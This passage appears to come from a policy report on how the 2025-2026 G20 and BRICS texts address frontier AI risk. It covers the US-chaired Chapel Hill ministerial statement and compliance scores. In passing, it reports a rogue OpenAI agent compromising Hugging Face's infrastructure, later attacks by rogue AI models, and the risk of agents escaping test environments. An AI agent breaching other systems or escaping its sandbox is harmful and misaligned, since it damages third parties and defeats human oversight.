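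BRICS leaders could also have responded to the warning without endorsing a pause, by expressing concern about the incidents, asking companies to report them, or requesting advice from the new UN scientific panel. None of these steps would have restricted a developer in a BRICS country. The debate over hierarchy therefore explains a reluctance to slow AI down better than it explains the lack of any reported response to the warning.

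Unlike most other members, China has companies that build highly capable models. It will chair BRICS in 2027 and write the first draft of that year's declaration. The leaders in New Delhi promised their full support for its presidency. China's record is mixed. The word "singularity" entered a leaders' declaration under its presidency in 2022, but its main AI proposal in 2026 was to share models more widely. If the 2027 declaration still does not mention severe harm, members could no longer attribute the omission to a chair without frontier developers.

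### The 2026 texts against the five questions

The answers for September are based on published summaries of the leaders' declaration and on its close match with the ministers' paragraph, so several are only probable.

| Question | BRICS foreign ministers' chair's statement, May 2026 | BRICS New Delhi declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes: job displacement, inequality and "potential risks" | Yes, according to MK, who does not specify the risks |
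| 2. A frontier risk? | No: "safety" and "potential risks", without any severe harm | Probably not: the summaries mention none |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No: AGI is covered only indirectly, through the 2025 statement | Probably not: the summaries refer to AI in general |
| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: the ministers promised to implement the 2025 statement, which has no such commitment | Probably not: MK reports no restraint on frontier development |
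| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | Partly: implementation of the 2025 statement, with no deadline or report | Unclear: the summaries name bodies for digital and industrial cooperation, but none for AI risk |

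## 2026: the G20 under the United States

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, just over a week after boycotting the Johannesburg summit. It ended most of the forum's working groups but made technology one of its three themes, which gave AI a larger share of the agenda. On 2 September 2026 technology ministers agreed on a joint statement, which the G20's digital ministers had failed to do a year earlier. They wrote about AI at greater length than G20 leaders ever had, mostly as a source of growth. They named no severe harm and left out much of the language on development, human oversight and safety that members had repeated since 2023.

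India, Brazil and South Africa all approached AI mainly as a development issue when they chaired the G20, which may explain why their declarations lack language on frontier risk. The change to a US chair helps to test this explanation because the Trump administration did not share that priority.

### Four working groups instead of 22

By 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups and three task forces (Romero and Patrick, *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*, 2025). The US presidency planned only four groups, one each on growth and deregulation, energy abundance, innovation, and trade. Palm Oil Magazine's *Back to Basics* (2026) places the growth and deregulation group under finance officials and the other three under the sherpas.

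The US State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists the three themes as fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. The administration presented this as a return to the forum's original purpose. A Treasury spokesman told reporters that "a back-to-basics approach at the G20 is long overdue" (Taipei Times, 2025).

Washington had considered deeper cuts. In July 2025, officials planned to end the groups and ministerial meetings on energy, health, commerce and the environment, keeping only the leaders' summit and the finance meetings, according to Daily Dispatch's *US eyes back-to-basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency next year* (2025). Energy and trade remain in a new form, but health and the environment have no group of their own. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, describes an agenda without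 climate, debt, development, inequality or sustainability.

The four groups do not include the Digital Economy Working Group, which had done most of the G20's work on AI, or South Africa's AI task force. Work on AI presumably moved to the innovation group. The Taipei Times also reported a plan to exclude UN organisations, though not the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The plan would exclude UNESCO, which had set up the policy facility that G20 leaders noted in Johannesburg.

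Romero and Patrick accept that some cutbacks made sense because the G20's growth had made it less coherent, but they worry more about the loss of continuity. On the day the United States took over G20.org from South Africa, it removed every earlier document from the site. The removal did not cancel anything governments had agreed, but it showed that the United States had little interest in building on those agreements.

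### South Africa's exclusion

In December 2025 US secretary of state Marco Rubio announced that his government would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during the 2026 US presidency of the group. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Rubio (2025) accused South Africa of ignoring American objections to joint statements and blocking American contributions to the negotiations. He also repeated discredited allegations about its treatment of the white Afrikaner minority. He wrote that Poland would join "to assume its rightful place in the G20".

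The G20 has no rule that lets a host suspend a member. Romero and Patrick warn that later hosts could retaliate in the same way. The Russian newspaper Izvestia's *Прошли демаршем* (2026) reports that by August most members opposed excluding South Africa, fearing it would damage the group's legitimacy and its work with the Global South. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked Washington to invite South Africa to Miami.

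South Africa chose to wait, and its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said in late October that the country had moved on and was already talking to the next host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). South Africa still planned to attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in November.

Because of the exclusion, South Africa was not at the technology ministers' meeting to defend the AI for Africa Initiative, which it had proposed. The African Union did take part, so Africa was still represented.

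### The six parts of the Chapel Hill statement

The G20 Innovation Ministerial took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Fingerlakes1.com's *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists representatives of Poland and every G20 member except South Africa. All 16 members that had accepted the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm were therefore present.

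The companies that build frontier models were also represented. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tom Brown of Anthropic were on the programme, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined by video.

The resulting *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) has about 2,000 words, almost the same as the BRICS statement on AI governance of 2025. It covers "emerging technologies" in general, but most of its examples concern AI. The ministers divided it into six "pillars":

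| Pillar | Main points |
|---|---|
| 1. Pro-innovation policy frameworks | Flexible rules that promote innovation, with a warning about "outdated or inflexible" regulation |
| 2. Technology for opportunity and prosperity | Trials of AI in public services such as health and education, with ways to measure the results |
| 3. Skilled technical workforce | Training, apprenticeships and AI education |
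| 4. Intellectual property | Protection for creators and trade secrets, with each country deciding how copyright applies to AI |
| 5. Standards | Technical standards that do not obstruct trade, and AI that helps countries compare them |
| 6. Supply chains | More varied suppliers, fewer barriers to trade and investment, and AI for monitoring logistics |

The ministers also adopted two companion texts. The first, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains 24 aims for governments, arranged by stage from research to everyday use. The second, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), deals with skills. Companies and universities can support it by signing *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a voluntary pledge from the US Commerce Department. Fingerlakes1.com noted that the White House announced no money, deadlines or means of enforcement for any of this.

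Three of the Carolina Principles matter most for the regulation of AI:

- Governments should apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies "where appropriate".
- They should limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address.
- They should take into account the cost of adopting a technology late or not at all.

Sector rules suit many uses of AI, since a medical regulator understands diagnostic tools and a banking supervisor understands lending decisions. But a general-purpose model does not belong to one sector, and it can do harm before anyone deploys it. Shortly before the meeting, a rogue OpenAI agent had compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, and it is hard to see which health, transport or banking regulator should have prevented this. The incident added to doubts about how closely developers monitor their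 own tests, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News.

The ministers also wrote that supervised test environments "carry lower risk" and should therefore be approved faster. That assumption is sensible for a delivery drone in a fenced field, but much less safe for an AI agent that may escape the test environment.

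A government that wants rules for frontier models could cite the second principle, because loss of control over an AI system is a highly novel consideration and few existing laws deal with it. The ministers left room for this argument but did not mention it.

### Safety and development compared with Johannesburg

Ministers in Chapel Hill had more room for safety than leaders had in Johannesburg. They used it for other things.

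| Subject | Johannesburg leaders' declaration, November 2025 | Chapel Hill ministers' statement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | Leaders "reaffirm" them | Ministers "acknowledge" them |
| Desired kind of AI | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Secure and trustworthy" |
| Human control | "Appropriate human oversight" | "Human-centric" innovation, without a word on oversight |
| Issues to address | Twelve, from human rights to data governance | No such list, though privacy, data protection and accountability come up under public services |
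| Regulation | No stated approach | Sector-specific and "risk-based", with new rules only for gaps |
| Inequality between countries | Access to computing power, training and data in Africa | Help for developing countries with intellectual property law, and voluntary cooperation on technology |
| United Nations | A role alongside other forums | Not mentioned |

The ministers still mentioned the AI Principles, once in the statement and once in the text on skills, but with a weaker verb than leaders had used in each of the previous three years. They did not repeat what the principles require on robustness or safety. Trump's first administration had accepted the principles in 2019, so the United States had no obvious reason to oppose them.

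The omission of "safe" was probably deliberate, since the statement keeps the other two adjectives from the agreed phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The phrase's close association with President Biden may be enough to explain the change. Security usually means protection against intruders, theft and sabotage, while safety also covers harm from a system that nobody has attacked. The statement and its companion texts use the word "safety" only once, in a list of test data that AI could help trading partners compare.

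The practical loss is small because the old phrase was so vague, but a sherpa who wants stronger wording now has a weaker text to start from.

The ministers came closest to discussing the testing of frontier models under the fifth pillar, where they encouraged members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models, partly to "advance measurement science for AI". That science could include testing whether a model helps people break into computer networks. But the ministers did not mention dangerous capabilities, and the sentence is as much about access as about measurement.

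Just before that, they affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Competition does much less to prevent severe misuse than to improve ordinary quality, because customers can judge whether a model is useful and cheap but are badly placed to judge whether it might help a stranger attack a hospital. They also have little reason to pay extra to prevent such an attack, since most of the harm would fall on the hospital.

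The ministers kept some language on development. They promised benefits for "all our peoples" more than ten times, wanted them "widely shared", and recognised "different levels of development". But they mainly meant sharing the benefits with workers and users within each country. They did not mention digital divides, inequality or Africa, and most of the help they offered poorer countries is voluntary.

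The ministers emphasized national sovereignty more strongly than in the previous year. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", language that would also fit a BRICS statement. The United States presumably saw it as a barrier to global rules, China and India as protection for their own rules, and the European Union as permission to keep its AI Act.

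The Chapel Hill statement gave less space to development than earlier G20 texts did, but the freed space went to growth, skills, copyright and trade rather than frontier risk. If the development agenda had been crowding out frontier risk, the subject should have had a better chance of appearing in this statement. Its omission is therefore harder to attribute to the Global South chairs alone, although this is only one statement, produced under an administration strongly opposed to regulation.

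### The request for no new oversight bodies

Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to create new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development. American officials gave several reasons:

- AI is already subject to many laws. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, spoke of "a thicket of laws that apply to AI", as quoted by Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.
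- Approval before release would hold back useful products. IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports a warning against an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States.
- Governments have regulated new technologies before. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, said they should not treat every one as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem".

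Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and thought companies should be responsible for safety, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Regulating only actual harm is reasonable for many products, because regulators can learn from small accidents, but it works badly where the first serious accident may be very large. Hugging Face had also already experienced some of this harm by September.

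The United States also had commercial interests at stake. Most of the biggest AI companies are American, and safety requirements can delay their releases or force them to change a product. Lighter rules abroad also make it easier to keep other countries using American technology. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Centre for a New American Security, told Reuters that competition from China had made the administration keener to keep them "within the American tech ecosystem".

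The objections were fairly restrained. Canada's government said it would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Immediately after the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, welcomed innovation but pointed to the recent attacks by rogue AI models. She said governments should prepare for such risks together, though agreement was "not easy" among so many countries. The text she had just helped to adopt does not mention this frontier risk.

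Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that in the same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Governments had created the board to deal with a different danger, but because it existed, it could warn them about this one. The case for a standing body on AI is similar, since it too could warn governments about dangers other than those it was created for.

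CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* reports that G20 members highlighted the use of AI in fraud and supported sharing information to disrupt it, in a statement on finance from which China partly dissented. Fraud on its own is not a frontier risk, but the members were more specific about it than the technology ministers were about any danger from AI.

The United States reportedly wanted the G20 to call on members to avoid new regulatory bodies, but neither the Carolina Principles nor the ministers' statement does so. The Star, which carried a Bloomberg report, had described the principles as containing such a call. The nearest wording is the preference for existing sector rules, and the passage on sovereignty leaves members free to set up any body they like. Perhaps the call was in an earlier draft and others had it removed, or perhaps American officials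 summarised their own aims when they briefed journalists. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that getting everyone to agree took an "enormous amount of work".

At home, the administration was less sure that existing rules were enough. According to Curi, the White House had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before their release. It was also debating a new AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. In June it had temporarily barred foreigners, including those in allied European countries, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Star interpreted the ban as a sign that Washington wanted to keep models capable of powerful cyberattacks from its adversaries.

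These policies are more consistent than they seem. The leading developers are in the United States, so an American review can reach models that a review in Argentina or Indonesia could not. Twenty separate approval systems might cost a great deal and add little safety. But avoiding that duplication would be a good argument for shared tests or a common body, and the administration opposed new bodies as well.

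The June ban also sharpens the dispute over fair access. China objected to being shut out of Anthropic's best models, and that week a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. Countries may resent losing access to a valuable frontier model even when it is dangerous enough to withhold. The ministers called for access to "secure and trustworthy" models without specifying who decides which ones qualify.

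### Trump's remarks on AI risk in the autumn

The president's tone changed several times after Chapel Hill. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That month, some of the executives who had just addressed the G20 ministers backed a call to slow AI development.

Three weeks later Trump created an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump now saw AI as at least partly a matter of national security.

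In early November Trump went a little further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

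He had therefore moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that somebody must manage it, but his position on international rules had not changed since September. The ministers' statement came first, so none of this could have influenced it. There is also no public sign that it changed what American negotiators wanted from the G20. The task force is a national body, and the November remark fits the Carolina Principles well.

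The change may have mattered more in direct talks with China. When the ministers met in Chapel Hill, Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in Washington within weeks, according to The Star. An agreement between the two main AI powers could do more about frontier risk than a paragraph accepted by twenty governments, but it would leave out nearly all the countries that use the G20 and BRICS to ask for a say.

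### The draft for Miami and the next chair

G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026. Their draft declaration is confidential, so outsiders know it mainly from remarks by officials, many of them Russian.

The sherpas held their second drafting meeting in Washington at the end of June. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites two delegates who said the United States wanted to remove language on poverty, the energy transition and gender, and preferred to focus on immigration, cross-border crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Neither list includes AI. Both delegates spoke anonymously and disliked the American approach, so their account may be one-sided.

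A third meeting discussed the draft at the start of October, and the Russian sherpa described the preparations as on course, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). A month later Alexander Pankin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the text was taking shape around the main problems of the world economy (Karpenko, *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*, 2026).

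By early December, a Russian diplomat had said publicly that members disagreed about several sections of the declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). According to Izvestia's *Заключить контакт* (2026), the main dispute is over trade, because the United States wants to update world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs and other members object. Neither report describes a dispute over AI. The sherpas have a final meeting from 10 to 12 December to settle the remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026).

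The only firm information about AI is that the Carolina Principles are to go to the leaders for formal adoption. The public accounts do not show whether the leaders will have a separate AI paragraph, whether references to "safe" AI or human oversight will return, or whether anyone has proposed language on severe harm. With South Africa absent and Poland invited, it is also unclear which countries would put their names to a consensus text.

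Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection published with the G20 Research Group, lists a contribution by Xi on "just, equitable" AI governance. Its cover describes the technology theme as supporting "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". That is the publisher's wording and does not show what the leaders will write.

The United Kingdom, which hosted the Bletchley summit, chairs the G20 in 2027 and will therefore write the first drafts of its statements. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, titled his contribution to the same collection "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda".

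### The Chapel Hill statement against the five questions

The answers cover both the ministers' statement and the Carolina Principles. The first answer is a narrow yes, because the ministers asked for protection from unspecified "risks" and mentioned privacy only as a condition for using AI well.

| Question | G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes, barely: privacy, changes to jobs and unspecified "risks" |
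| 2. A frontier risk? | No: "secure and trustworthy" AI, without any severe harm or loss of control |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No: the same principles apply to all emerging technologies |
| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: the ministers aim to rely on existing sector rules and add new ones only for gaps |
| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | No: only voluntary cooperation and a company pledge on skills |

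## What the promises led to

Governments can easily make promises in a declaration, so their later actions are a better guide to what they take seriously. Since 2023, researchers in Toronto and Moscow have scored how well members kept two G20 and BRICS promises on AI and one on digital platforms. Members got full marks for both AI promises, but these only required them to keep talking about the subject. The practical follow-up has mostly concerned access to AI, and none of it clearly came from a G20 or BRICS commitment on frontier risk.

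### How the Toronto researchers score a promise

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tracked what members do about their summit promises since the first leaders' meeting in 2008. Its researchers begin by counting the commitments in a declaration, meaning specific, public statements of intent that members have agreed collectively. They found 290 in the 2023 New Delhi declaration. Kirton, who directs the group, and Warren elsewhere gave the total as 242, so even the counting involves some judgement.

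The researchers then choose a few commitments to monitor, nine from New Delhi and 13 from Rio de Janeiro a year later. They look for promises that matter to the summit and the world, reflect the host's priorities and cover the breadth of the agenda. Members must also be able to make measurable progress on them within a year. The selection is not random, so the average score does not show what share of all promises members kept.

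Analysts collect public evidence of each member's relevant actions between one summit and the next. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the goal. They then average the scores and convert the average, S, to a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). An average of 0 becomes 50 per cent, which does not necessarily mean that half the members kept the promise, since all of them might have kept it only partly.

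### Full marks for discussing AI

The group scored the leaders' promise in the New Delhi declaration to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The stated purpose was to "unlock the full potential of AI, equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks". All 20 members assessed received +1, for an average of 100 per cent. The researchers did not score the African Union, which had only just joined. No other commitment from that summit got full marks, and the average for all nine was 85 per cent. Russia, which had the lowest overall score, earned its only +1 on AI.

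The scoring rules make this result less impressive. A member had to promote both international cooperation and further discussion of AI governance, but the G20 Research Group counted spoken support as action. Cooperation without discussion of governance would have scored 0. The group defined the risks as bias and threats to privacy, digital security and safety, and added wider problems such as changes in the labour market and new digital divides. It did not require action on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

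The evidence for Argentina's +1 score includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and the UN General Assembly's adoption of the American resolution on AI in March 2024. The assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, so almost any G20 country could have claimed the same credit. Argentina took a more substantial step that May, when it took part in adopting a Council of Europe treaty on AI, but the score does not distinguish this from holding a seminar and a conference.

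The seminar also shows why compliance does not prove that a summit caused anything. Argentina co-organised it on 20 September 2023, eleven days after the declaration's date, but it was the third in a series, and the organisers had almost certainly planned it before the leaders met. The larger Bletchley summit raises the same problem, because Britain announced it in June 2023, before the declaration. A government that attended that November was plainly discussing AI governance with other countries. Under these rules, work on frontier risk that began elsewhere could therefore count as keeping a G20 promise that did not mention frontier risk.

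### A more demanding promise in Rio

*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) did not score any of the Rio declaration's promises on AI governance. The digital commitment it scored came from the passage on disinformation, in which leaders emphasised "the need for digital platforms' transparency and responsibility" and said they "will work with platforms and relevant stakeholders in this regard".

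This asked for more than further discussion. For a +1, a member had to take strong action in meetings both with platforms and with others, such as civil society or international organisations. Wu and Kaur gave Meta, TikTok, WhatsApp and X as examples of platforms. The results were more varied than for AI in New Delhi:

| Score | Members |
|---|---|
| +1 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Union |
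| 0 | Argentina, Italy, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United States, African Union |
| −1 | Mexico |

Thirteen of the 21 members scored +1, seven scored 0 and one scored −1, for an average of about +0.57. This converts to 50 × (0.57 + 1), or about 79 per cent, although only 62 per cent of the members complied fully.

The categories leave analysts some discretion. Wu and Kaur give a 0 for "moderate" action with both groups in one place and for "weak" action in another. Moving a few members to another category would change the average noticeably, so small differences between commitments mean little.

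Wu and Kaur report that the average score for all 13 Rio commitments was 70 per cent and that the United States scored lowest, at 27 per cent. President Trump, who had not agreed to the declaration, was in office for most of the period, so the US score partly measures whether a new government kept its predecessor's promises.

Compliance scores for the Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 do not seem to have been published yet. In *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met*, Kaur and Wu (2025) instead graded how closely the declaration matched goals that analysts had written before the summit. The goal for AI governance was frameworks that ensure transparency, accountability and fairness, reduce bias and promote safety. Kaur and Wu matched it to the leaders' familiar list of issues and gave it a C+, or 68 per cent. The analysts could consider "what the world needs" when setting goals,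 but they did not ask for anything on severe harm either.

### The Moscow score for BRICS

Researchers at RANEPA, a Russian state academy, use the same scale for BRICS. They worked with a Toronto team until the two groups began publishing separately with the 2023 summits. In *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report*, Ignatov, Popova and colleagues (2025) selected eight of the 250 commitments they counted in the Kazan declaration. One was to "encourage policy exchanges and dialogues on Artificial Intelligence". The report puts the rest of that sentence, including the aim of a global framework and the reference to malicious use, in brackets.

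All nine members assessed received a score of +1: Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Russia, South Africa and the UAE. The assessment covered October 2024 to May 2025, when BRICS officials were already negotiating the leaders' statement on AI governance, and a member that took part in those talks would very likely have passed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of improvement over the 76 per cent average for digital commitments from earlier BRICS summits.

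The researchers were also scoring a summit that their own government had hosted, and Russia shared the highest overall score with China, at 94 per cent. They did give Russia a 0 on food and agriculture, but a second team's scores would still be useful. No comparable scores seem to exist for the July 2025 AI statement, which is unfortunate because the statement called for more than dialogue.

| Summit | Promise scored | Members assessed | Result |
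|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and discussions on AI governance | 20 | 100% |
| BRICS Kazan, 2024 | Encourage policy exchanges and dialogues on AI | 9 | 100% |
| G20 Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Work with digital platforms and others on transparency | 21 | 79% |

Members complied best with the two promises that required the least of them. Similarly, in the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026), Sonja Dobson attributes the G7's high compliance on development to "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". Three scores are too few to establish a pattern for AI, but they give no reason to treat a score of 100 per cent as a sign of unusual commitment. They show that governments kept AI on their diplomatic agendas, which most would probably have done anyway.

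### The China-BRICS centre

China had set up the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center by October 2024, when Xi presented it to the Kazan summit. Its clearest public result is the high-level forum on AI in Brasília, which BRICS leaders acknowledged in July 2025. There is little public evidence of what members have built or changed because of the centre.

Xi presented the centre as a way to develop AI, and Chinese researchers describe BRICS cooperation in similar terms. *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) begins with AI's role in innovation, economic competitiveness and industrial upgrading. A centre with Chinese backing could be a good place to compare tests of highly capable models, since China is the BRICS member with the most advanced developers. There is no public sign that the centre has hosted such comparisons.

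BRICS has made less progress on common rules, although its leaders called for an "effective global governance framework" in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, Russia's BRICS sherpa, Sergey Ryabkov, said it was too early to speak of a single BRICS framework for AI. Members were aligning their national positions and shared principles rather than writing binding standards.

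### AI for Africa and the UNESCO facility

South Africa's G20 presidency produced more specific offers of help. These included the AI for Africa Initiative and UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility. The G20's business forum also announced plans for a $100 million fund, combining different kinds of capital, for African start-ups, iAfrica reported. The UAE pledged $1 billion for AI infrastructure across Africa, according to allAfrica's *G20 Summit Ends With Commitment to Multilateralism, Despite U.S. Boycott*.

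The UAE pledge is the largest sum in any of this follow-up, but the UAE is a member of BRICS and not the G20, and it made the pledge alone rather than as part of a joint G20 funding commitment. Neither figure shows how much money has reached a project. African researchers and companies particularly need computing power, so the most useful evidence would be how much new capacity they can use and at what price.

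The AI for Africa Initiative then lost its main sponsor within the G20 when the United States excluded South Africa. In allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026), Peter Fabricius writes that Washington dropped almost all of South Africa's Africa-focused agenda, with little resistance from the African Union or other members that care about development. Because the initiative was a voluntary platform, the new chair did not have to abolish it, and losing the chair's attention was probably enough to slow it down.

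The UNESCO facility depends less on who chairs the G20 because it belongs to an organisation with its own staff and members. It can advise governments on AI policy even if the G20 never mentions it again. But the Johannesburg leaders set no target for how many countries it should help and did not ask for a report on what its advice changed.

G20 promises to Africa have long had this problem. SAIIA's *G20 Commitments to Africa* (2025), a handbook on how those promises have been implemented since 2008, recommends measuring development outcomes better and cooperating more closely on policy design. Both would help with AI. Counting meetings or announcements cannot show whether a hospital in Ethiopia has a useful diagnostic tool or whether an official in Kenya can assess the safety of such a tool.

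### The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

In July 2025, BRICS leaders promised to help establish two UN bodies on AI. The General Assembly created both that August in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. No G20 or BRICS country, including the United States, blocked them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and summarize it each year for governments, without telling them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

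The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and Russia supported the appointments, as did many American allies. The United States argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, which was consistent with its opposition to new AI bodies in the G20. It did not object specifically to studying severe risk.

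The resolution allows both bodies to address frontier risk but does not require them to. The panel's experts could examine whether models help criminals make biological weapons, or how developers might lose control of an advanced system. The Dialogue's topics include safe, secure and trustworthy AI and human oversight, alongside capacity gaps, human rights and open models. The resolution does not single out the most capable systems, and it limits both bodies to non-military matters. The panel has no power to make companies hand over test results, so it depends largely on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

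A vote for the panel is weak evidence of concern about frontier AI, because BRICS governments could have supported it while thinking only about inequality. The panel could still matter for frontier risk. If its experts clearly describe a severe danger, a G20 or BRICS sherpa could cite a scientific assessment from a body that both China and most American allies supported.

### Whether any follow-up concerned frontier risk

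The nearest G20 example comes from finance. CADE reports that finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. They backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation and financial stability. The Financial Stability Board warned them about AI-driven cyber risk the same week. A large AI-assisted attack on banks or payment systems would be a frontier risk in the sense used here.

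That warning did not result from a G20 promise on AI, and it covered only one kind of harm in one sector. It still suggests that G20 institutions can address severe AI risk when the risk falls within an existing mandate. Loss of control over a general-purpose model is less clearly part of a finance ministry's work.

BRICS has promised action more directly. In a joint media statement issued in New York in September 2025, its foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the leaders' AI statement, along with that year's declarations on climate finance and disease (BRICS, 2025). They repeated the promise about AI in May 2026, but there is no public record of a joint BRICS test, safety standard or incident-reporting system.

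Some members have acted on severe risk outside the G20 and BRICS. For example, some backed Britain's 2023 statement on testing, and the United States restricted foreign access to two frontier models. Neither step depended on a promise in a G20 or BRICS declaration.
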